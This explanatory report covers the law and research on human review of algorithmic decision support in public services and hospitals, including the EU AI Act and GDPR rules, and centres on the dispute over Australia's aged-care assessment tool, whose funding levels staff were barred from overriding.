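# Human oversight of AI decision support in public services and hospitals

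## What oversight rules require and what a reviewer needs to meet them

Human oversight of AI decision support means that a person checks what software recommends, and changes it where it is wrong, before an organization acts on it. For example, police officers in Spain receive a risk score from such software when a woman reports violence by a partner. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score beside reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. Clinicians in many American hospitals get an alert when a program estimates that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each case, an employee is formally responsible for what happens next.

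Legislators rely on the employee who reviews an AI system's recommendations as a safeguard, often without evidence that people can do the job, as the policy scholar Ben Green has objected. The employee's ability to do it depends on what they see on the screen, how much time they have, whether the computer accepts a different answer, and what their manager thinks of them if they enter one.

### From data entry to decision

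A decision support system is software that gives a score, classification, alert or draft to a person who is formally responsible for the decision. It may use a neural network trained on millions of images, a statistical formula with a dozen weights, or a set of fixed rules written by hand, and these can look much the same to the person reading the result. The deployer is the organization that uses the system in its work, as distinct from the vendor or developer that built it (the "provider" in EU law). The reviewer is the member of staff whom the deployer expects to check the output before it takes effect. An override occurs when the reviewer replaces the output with a different one.

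*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyzes CT images of the head for bleeding in the brain, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of hemorrhage. To see where people come into the process, suppose a hospital has such a tool and a patient arrives after a fall.

1. Long before the patient arrives, the hospital chose the tool and somebody set the probability above which it raises a flag. Managers could have tested it on the hospital's own scans and workflow, a step known as local validation, and could have moved the threshold or declined to buy.
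2. A clinician orders the scan and a radiographer takes it. Either of them can catch a mislabeled patient or a blurred image, which the software may process as if nothing were amiss.
3. The software computes a probability and compares it with the threshold. Nobody acts in the moment this takes, and the settings from stage 1 govern the result.
4. A radiologist reads the images with the flag in view, and agrees with it or overrides it.
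5. The emergency doctor decides on treatment. With the patient in the room, the doctor can query a report that does not fit the symptoms.
6. Weeks later a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and a safety officer checks whether the tool's accuracy has drifted. They can press for retraining, or for the hospital to switch the tool off.

"Human in the loop" usually refers to stage 4, which Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight. They add two slower layers. In systemic oversight, people study performance over many cases and redesign the system or the work around it. In compliance oversight, officers enforce regulations and contracts. Both layers belong to institutional oversight, meaning control by the organization and outside bodies over whether and how people use the system.

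The slower layers of oversight matter because a reviewer who examines only flagged cases can't catch the errors in unflagged ones. If the tool misses a bleed, it raises no flag, and that reviewer has nothing to override. Radiologists also read the unflagged scans, though perhaps later in the day, so they can still find the bleed. A benefits office that investigates only high-scoring claims doesn't check the rest, and it may never learn which low scores were wrong.

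An auditor cannot tell whether stage 4 works from the override rate alone, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose the software produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers change 50. If all 50 changes are to wrong outputs, 50 errors remain. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they will correct about 5 wrong outputs and make about 45 correct ones wrong, which leaves about 140 errors, more than the software made by itself. The override rate is 5 percent in both cases. To distinguish them, an auditor needs to know the true outcome of at least a sample of cases.

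Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the harm it prevents, and they describe three ways of preventing it, each harder than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, a person spots bad outputs and overrides them. In synergy, people intervene only when outputs are wrong, so that person and system together outperform either alone. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but cannot, or does not, correct errors.

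### What the AI Act demands of providers and deployers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions on eligibility for public benefits and several kinds of police risk assessment. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. A system that only executes rules written entirely by people may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, however much it affects the people it is used on. US federal agencies have a separate category, "high-impact AI".

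Duties on the provider stand in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official consolidated text as of July 2026. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way the people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

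- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

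The requirement on automation bias is weaker than the others on the list. A provider must enable reviewers to stay *aware* of the bias, and a warning in a manual might arguably achieve that without changing how anybody behaves late in the day with many cases left. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. It requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not bind police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

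The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces compliance. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must inform them. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database.

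The two articles set fairly demanding requirements for who reviews and what reviewers must be able to do, but they are much less specific about working conditions. Neither sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but a manager with a backlog could dispute that reading.

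### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them about a week before that date. Its recitals give the reasons: technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up the national authorities, and costs would have risen too far to justify keeping the date.

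| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including AI literacy; the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
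| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The August 2025 entries follow the amended Article 113 as it appears in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the consolidated text.

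High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the Act unless somebody significantly changes their design. Systems that public authorities use are the exception (last row), so a welfare office with an old scoring tool has until August 2030 to comply. In medicine, it is also uncertain which requirements will apply in full. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements because product law already gives equivalent or better protection. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit, but Article 26 is not.

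One duty that affects reviewers already applies, though the same regulation relaxed it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. In December 2026, the AI Act therefore requires a hospital to support its staff's general understanding of AI, but does not yet require it to give the radiologist at stage 4 the training and authority to overrule a flag.

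### Article 22 of the GDPR and scores that settle the matter

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is already in force. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law, and Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether the processing uses machine learning or a simple formula. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes the decision and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

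The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organization can have an employee sign off on software's answer and then claim that a human decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), generally known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the outline of its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally could not explain a score they had not calculated. If the court had treated only the lender's refusal as the decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from either party.

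The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the organization that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU took that phrase from the German court that referred the case, and in discussing bank lending it also described a score that "plays a determining role". It did not set a percentage, but the German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

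The judges added that Article 22, where it applies, is a prohibition in principle, and nobody has to invoke it individually. An organization that relies on an exception must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. According to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court in Wiesbaden had to decide whether German law supplied a valid exception.

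For public services, the ruling suggests that an authority cannot rely on having an employee make the final decision if a supplier's score determines the outcome in nearly every case. It is less clear whether this applies to a public body that computes its own scores, because the judges stressed that three parties were involved, including an outside agency. The judges also did not need to decide how much a caseworker must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, because nobody disputed that the score itself was. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, but a draft compromise in the Council of member-state governments appeared to have dropped that change by March 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

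### Four conditions for effective oversight

The statutes do not specify what makes a reviewer effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to answer this question. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions that a reviewer must meet, all of them necessary, to achieve it.

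A reviewer has *epistemic access* when they know well enough, though not perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. A benefits officer lacks it if they can see that a claim scored 8 out of 10 but not that the score is based on someone else's debt record.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer influence. For example, a caseworker may be able to type an objection into a comment box, but nobody reads it and the system stops the payment anyway.

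*Self-control* means that the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Drunkenness and severe lack of sleep clearly undermine it, but a badly designed job can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person would inevitably lose focus.

A reviewer has *fitting intentions* when they want to do the job properly. The paper's example of failure is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of color highly. A more common case is probably a clerk whose manager counts closed files and who accepts every output to close them faster.

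Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to several of the four conditions, including epistemic access, because the reviewer cannot read the file, and causal power, because the chance to step in may pass. They think accountability can help or harm oversight. Someone who expects to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, but someone who must file a report after every override, and doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let an output stand that they know is wrong. Conflicting roles can also harm oversight, and they give the example of a hiring manager who must invite only the strongest candidates while also correcting unfairness in the ranking.

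These conditions are a conceptual proposal, not an experimental result. They depend heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose, since a stop button may be enough in a factory and useless in an asylum office. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Because of the vagueness, two honest observers could disagree about whether a given police officer had "sufficient" knowledge. The list is useful for identifying where oversight fails. Training will not help a reviewer whose software blocks corrections, and an override button is little use to one who has twenty seconds per case. The AI Act covers knowledge and power in some detail, self-control only indirectly through its provisions on automation bias and support, and incentives hardly at all.

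### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can affect even reviewers who have the right information. Sterz and colleagues quote a psychological definition that describes it as using an automated output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A reviewer who relies on the output instead of checking the case may act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because no alert appeared.

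Reviewers become less attentive when a tool is nearly always right, because checking every output is a poor use of time and it is rational to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call learned carelessness. One possible countermeasure is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the output, because seeing a high risk score first can anchor their judgment and draw their attention to whatever fits it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly reduce this effect, but also makes them less willing to accept the system.

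Much of the classic research on automation bias comes from aviation and other technical settings. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in government work. They also tested for a second bias, which they named selective adherence, where people follow advice when it fits their prior beliefs, particularly stereotypes about a group, and discount it when it does not. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a hypothetical personnel decision about schoolteachers. They received a prediction of how the teachers would perform, along with other information that gave reason to doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people trust machines too much, the first group should have followed the doubtful prediction more often.

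There was no evidence of automation bias in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second also varied whether the unfavorable prediction concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. Participants followed the advice more readily when it matched the stereotype, a pattern called selective adherence, and did so to a similar degree whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and showed no sign of automation bias or selective adherence.

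Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that timing explains the civil servants' result. They ran that experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud, relying partly on a risk model with discriminatory effects. Officials may therefore have been unusually alert to biased algorithms. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because there is no comparable sample of civil servants from before the scandal.

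The experiments that found no automation bias compared trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert. They indicate that participants did not trust advice more because it came from a machine, which is evidence against the assumption that officials will defer to whatever a computer tells them. They do not show that participants trusted either source the right amount. Each participant also made a single decision, with no queue and no previous experience of the tool, whereas learned carelessness builds up over hundreds of uneventful cases. The finding on stereotypes suggests a different risk. A reviewer who corrects errors about people like themselves but lets other errors through will make the service unfair, even though their override rate looks acceptable.

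### The moral crumple zone

When a wrong output gets through, the reviewer is likely to be held responsible because their name is on the file. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the moral and legal blame and so protect the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over the system's behavior.

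Elish's cases come from industry and aviation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control room light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve had stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators who misread the situation. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots, suddenly in charge of an aircraft that automation normally flew, stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots did make errors, but Elish objects to accounts that leave out the design and training decisions that put them in a position to make those errors.

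Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. On this account, a reviewer who lacks any one of these is not morally responsible for the error, even if their job description makes them accountable. If the organization holds the reviewer responsible anyway, the result is a moral crumple zone. Gaube and colleagues similarly complain that badly designed oversight gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Responsibility can also be shared, and a deployer that chose the system, set the caseload and decided which fields staff could edit will often meet the three conditions more fully than the employee who clicked "accept". Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, but no one can enforce them until December 2027 at the earliest.

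## Australia's aged-care assessments: staff barred from changing the algorithm's result

In Australia, an assessment delegate signs the decision on how much home care an older person will receive. The delegate relies on an assessor's interview with the applicant and on a funding level that software calculates from the assessor's answers. Since 1 November 2025, neither the delegate nor the assessor has been allowed to change that level, even if both think it is wrong. Of the four conditions of effective oversight, only causal power is missing, and the government withheld it deliberately.

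The money comes from Support at Home, a national program with eight ongoing funding levels. At launch these ran from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from Mable, an online marketplace for care. An error of one level can make a large difference, since level 4 pays about A$7,700 a year more than level 3. The federal health department developed and deploys the software, known as the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The department pays other organizations to carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total.

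### From an interview to a funding level

The IAT is a digital questionnaire whose answers feed a set of algorithms. *Aged care single assessment system*, by Australia's national audit office (ANAO), calls the method "rules-based". The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists it is not artificial intelligence. The same answers always produce the same level. Internal papers that the department released under freedom-of-information law explain most of the calculation. An application proceeds roughly as follows.

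1. The applicant waits for an assessment. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were waiting, for an average of 53.5 days outside hospitals.
2. An assessor visits or telephones and fills in the questionnaire. Some answers carry over from an earlier screening.
3. Where the answers call for it, the assessor uses one or more of 11 validated clinical instruments. The versions in the tool's 2023 pilot included scales for incontinence and depression, a mobility index and tests of memory and thinking.
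4. The algorithm works out the applicant's functional abilities, meaning what he or she can do unaided.
5. It then takes account of how well the applicant's needs are already being met. Someone who cannot cook but whose daughter brings dinner every night has fewer unmet needs than someone who lives alone.
6. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and similar help.
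7. The result is one of the eight Support at Home levels, a place in a separate program for more basic help, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing home support.
8. For Support at Home, a separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.
9. The delegate signs. The applicant receives a notice with a summary of needs and goals, the level, the quarterly budget and any approved services, as the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025) sets out.

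The algorithm is "rules-based", but the Aged Care Rules 2025, which have the force of law, set out only part of it. They specify how it treats functional abilities and met needs. For the compounding factors, it uses regression equations (statistical formulas with weights fitted to data from past cases) that are not in the Rules. An applicant with the Rules and all of the assessor's answers therefore could not work out the level.

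The priority category can matter as much as the money. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait that the algorithm had rated acceptable. One death cannot show how well the priorities work in general, but the tool had also repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, a fatal condition in which patients can lose movement and speech within months. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease.

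### How the department closed off the override

The tool grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which in 2021 recommended replacing two existing assessment programs with one. In April 2023 the department began a three-month pilot, during which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on.

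Taylor Fry's review was much more cautious than later references to the pilot suggest. The firm examined the data, not the model. It mainly considered whether the data could support a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and it called such a trial period prudent. Its opinion relied partly on the department being free to keep a person in charge of the final funding decision. The review's scope excluded whether the system would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker". Taylor Fry understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to decide how much responsibility a person would keep.

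The review also found that the pilot had collected little data with some instruments. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or about 660 people, had completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, fecal incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people had met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests until the department reminded them partway through the pilot. If the compounding-factor equations draw on these instruments, the pilot gave a weak basis for estimating their weights. The department later revised the algorithm using over 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25.

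In May 2025, official guidance still allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare. The position changed in October. On the 14th, officials circulated "dot points on override", which stated that delegates must classify people by the criteria and methods in the Rules. The following week they discussed a list of difficult scenarios, and one official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out much of this exchange before releasing it, partly on grounds of legal privilege, so the advice behind the change is not public.

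The department announced the new limits on 31 October 2025, one day before the program began. In a message to the workforce, it introduced version 8.1 of the assessment manual and said that staff could override the tool only to recommend a place in a residential home or certain short-term programs, such as end-of-life care. They were not to use an override to move someone from one level to another, such as from level 3 to level 4. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, writes that the department removed the override before launch, but the internal papers suggest that the button stayed on the screen. An assessor who pressed it would have to enter a reason. From 1 November the department would monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessor's employer as part of "contract management". Officials promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an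 employer that depends on a government contract has a reason to discourage its staff from using the override even when it is allowed.

Officials also prepared answers for anxious assessment organizations. One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone would know that the algorithm's result was correct. The suggested answer was to cite the 22,000 assessments, assessors' judgment in filling in the questionnaire, and the department's plans to monitor and update the algorithm. None of this helps an applicant whose answers are accurate but whose level is still too low. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was no, but they should consider the culturally appropriate instruments in the tool. One of these, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the tests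 that assessors had barely used in the first half of the pilot.

### A decision the delegate signs but cannot alter

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, the delegate approves access to funded services (section 65) and decides the classification level (section 78). The section 78 decision must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules, and section 81-10 of the Rules contains the criteria for home support. The department reads these criteria as exhaustive. On that reading, if an applicant's answers meet the criteria for level 5, the delegate has no legal power to approve level 4 or level 6, even if a clinician would recommend it.

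Senator Paul Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, disputed this reading. He pointed out that section 81-10 does not mention overriding an assessment, and that nobody raised such a ban when the Rules came before his Senate committee. The department can reasonably answer that an official who must apply fixed criteria does not need a further rule against ignoring them. That argument is weaker for the compounding factors, because the Rules do not contain the equations that help determine the level. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Consultation draft aged care rules 2025* (2025), published in April, already had a section 81-10 on classification criteria, yet guidance issued in May let assessors adjust results. Either the department changed its view of the law between May and October or the people who wrote the guidance had not noticed the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who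 investigates complaints about federal agencies, later agreed that staff have no authority under current law to replace the result.

Staff have some influence over the inputs to the calculation. A delegate who finds an error can request a correction within 42 days of the decision, and since June 2026 a delegate can also return a completed questionnaire to the assessor before signing. Both routes deal with wrong answers. An assessor who believes the answers are right but the level is wrong has no legitimate way to act on that belief.

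Some assessors may be getting around the ban by changing the answers they enter. HelloCare (2026) quotes a member of a Facebook group, who works as both assessor and delegate, describing how they manipulated the inputs to get better results for clients. This is a single anecdote, and nobody knows how common the practice is. It would be worse for the department than open overrides, which managers can count and which come with a recorded reason. Altered answers look like any others, so if the department keeps using completed assessments to revise its algorithm, it would be fitting the equations partly to false answers.

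Assessors cannot change the result, so their main role is to collect accurate answers, and the conditions for doing this may be poor. For *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, Egan (2026) interviewed two experienced former assessors, who described a lack of training and unrealistic expectations about how many assessments they could complete. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that one in four people now being assessed will never meet their assessor. A telephone interviewer cannot see that an applicant holds on to the furniture to cross the room, and an applicant who is proud or confused may not mention it.

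In April 2026 the department nevertheless attributed incorrect classifications to the assessors who fill in the questionnaire, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point". An assessor's wrong answer will often produce a wrong classification, but to know that assessors are at fault, the department would have to show that the algorithm gives the right classification when the answers are right. Without that evidence, its explanation makes assessors what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

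### What the review requests can show

An applicant who disagrees with the level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports 989 requests since the tool became mandatory in November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. The department had finalized 606 of the 989 by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
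| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Among the 224 requests that ended with the department either affirming or changing the decision, it changed 59 percent. This high rate indicates that a fair number of the people who persisted had good reason to. It is not the tool's error rate, because people are more likely to ask for a review if they think the decision is badly wrong, and if they have the energy or a relative to pursue it. People with dementia and no family are probably underrepresented, though they may be among those most harmed by a wrong level. Nobody is likely to complain about getting too much, so the requests provide almost no information about overpayment.

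The number of requests is also hard to interpret. It rose almost sixfold even though the new system had been running for well under a year, but the government had also launched a new program, with new rules and heavy press coverage. Withdrawals are ambiguous too, because applicants might withdraw after a fresh assessment gave them a better result, or they might give up.

Some of the 92 affirmed decisions may also have been wrong. If review officials must apply the same criteria as the delegate, they can correct a mistaken answer but must affirm a poor result that the algorithm produced from accurate answers. In that case, the 132 changes would mostly reflect assessors' errors, and the algorithm's errors would be counted among the affirmed decisions. The published totals do not separate assessors' errors from the algorithm's.

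Complaints from the sector have a similar limitation. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. These show that staff and families repeatedly received results they considered wrong, but not what share of all assessments this involved. Providers also have a financial interest, since they earn more from clients with higher budgets.

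### Robodebt and the Ombudsman's report

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* treats Robodebt as a precedent. Robodebt, a welfare debt program that began in 2015, also relied on a simple fixed rule. Officials took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July, when the Australian tax year begins, and December, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits from January. Averaging would make it look as if the student had earned A$500 every fortnight, including while on benefits, and the government would demand money back unless the student could prove otherwise. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, but the program shifted most of that work to the people accused of owing money. The government conceded in 2019 that a debt based on averaging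 alone was unlawful, and a royal commission published its findings in 2023. One important difference is that the aged-care tool has a basis in legislation. Like Robodebt, though, it leaves the affected person to find the error and ask for a correction.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation of the IAT in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called human oversight, transparency and review essential. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's central finding was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate,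 and that the public could not tell how the IAT turned answers into results.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first, 17.1, was for a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, an explanation in plain language, and public access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It seems a little harsh to hold one department responsible for the lack of a government-wide auditor, but it could have published the algorithm. In an email about recommendation 17.1 on 19 October 2025, before the tool's launch, an official wrote that independent experts could scrutinize the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official also acknowledged that the regression equations were missing from the Rules.

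The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost a year later and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an applicant's result. Without more transparency, the Ombudsman wrote, the tool was a "technological black box". The official and the Ombudsman used the term differently. The equations are simple enough for a statistician to follow, as the official said, but this does not help an applicant or assessor who cannot see them.

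The investigation examined whether the assessments were administered fairly. It did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it does not prove that the algorithm underfunds people. Nor does it show that the results are accurate, and the department has not published a test of that either.

### Does consistency justify removing discretion?

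The department defends the ban on overrides as a way to protect other applicants. Aged-care funding is capped, so if one assessor is generous, somebody else may wait longer. Assessors work for different organizations across a very large country, and two of them might give the same person different levels. An algorithm treats people with the same recorded needs in the same way. On this view, if assessors could raise the level whenever they saw fit, applicants with a sympathetic assessor or a forceful family would do better than others with equal needs, and the total cost would gradually rise.

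This argument is serious, and many proposals to restore human judgment pass over it too quickly. Human judgment does vary, which is unfair to people who receive less as a result. But a consistent method can still be wrong for a whole group. If the equations give too little weight to early dementia, for example, everyone with early dementia will get too little funding. The method is also consistent only in how it treats the answers recorded in the questionnaire. Two assessors may still disagree about whether a man can shower safely, or whether to use a particular instrument. Their disagreement then affects his funding through the answers they enter, even though neither can override the result.

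Hal Swerissen, a health-policy academic, makes a related criticism in Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. He argues that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Whether they compound depends on how the tool combines them, since random errors in different measures can partly cancel out. A clinician who used the same instruments would also be working with the same errors. Swerissen's stronger criticism is that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people go on to need or what happens to them. He also suspects that the algorithm sets funding systematically lower than experts would, but without such studies this is unconfirmed.

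The department responds to such doubts by citing the 22,000 pilot assessments and the 200,000 from 2024–25. But Liao reports that nobody had trialed the algorithm before rollout, a fact that emerged at a parliamentary hearing. These accounts can both be true, because assessors tried out the questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman noted that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Large numbers of completed questionnaires help to fit an algorithm, but checking whether its levels are right requires comparing them with an independent judgment of what each person needs.

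Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, has also argued on grounds of cost. In a radio interview quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, he said the previous program had left about A$4 billion unspent that could have gone to people in need. This suggests poor allocation, but inconsistent assessors may not have been the cause, since people may also leave money unspent because they cannot find a care worker. Rae later said that a bill to restore the override would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, described these claims as unsubstantiated.

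Rae's cost estimate of A$6 billion is hard to reconcile with his statement that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". The average gap between neighboring funding levels is about A$9,600 a year, so A$6 billion would move about 620,000 people up one level for a year, or 155,000 people for four years. If most of the cost is higher funding, the estimate implies that assessors would overrule the algorithm for a very large number of people. Perhaps Rae expected assessors to give in to pressure and raise levels that were already correct. Otherwise, the estimate implies that professionals would often find the algorithm's level too low, as its critics have been saying.

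The department could also allow overrides with restrictions, such as requiring a second clinician to agree and investigating offices that raise levels unusually often. It already has software that requires a reason for each override and staff who monitor how often each organization makes them. Allowing overrides would cost money and reduce consistency somewhat, but the department would also learn from the recorded reasons which kinds of case the algorithm handles badly. Under the ban, it learns about them mainly from complaints.

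### The override bill and the government's narrower route

The government changed its position slowly. In March 2026 Rae said the tool was "doing a good job". In June his department began a rapid review of how the tool sets priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review would not cover human oversight. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill by the opposition senator Anne Ruston, co-sponsored by the Greens and the independent David Pocock. Only the governing Labor Party opposed it. That morning Rae had promised a mechanism of his own.

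Ruston's bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result, require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could act where the tool had *under-identified* a person's needs or urgency. An override that mostly raises levels would address the complaints but would not correct levels that are too high, so the government's worry about cost has some substance. In *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments*, the opposition MP Andrew Wallace acknowledged that the bill also needed the approval of the House of Representatives. Labor has a majority there.

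Rae's alternative would let the delegate escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could exercise discretion. The Ombudsman wanted Parliament to give that discretion to the delegates themselves.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | In which cases | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruston's bill | Qualified assessors | The tool has understated needs or urgency | Passed the Senate in July 2026 |
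| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The department "noted" it in October 2026 |
| Government's review route | System Governor, after a delegate escalates the case | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

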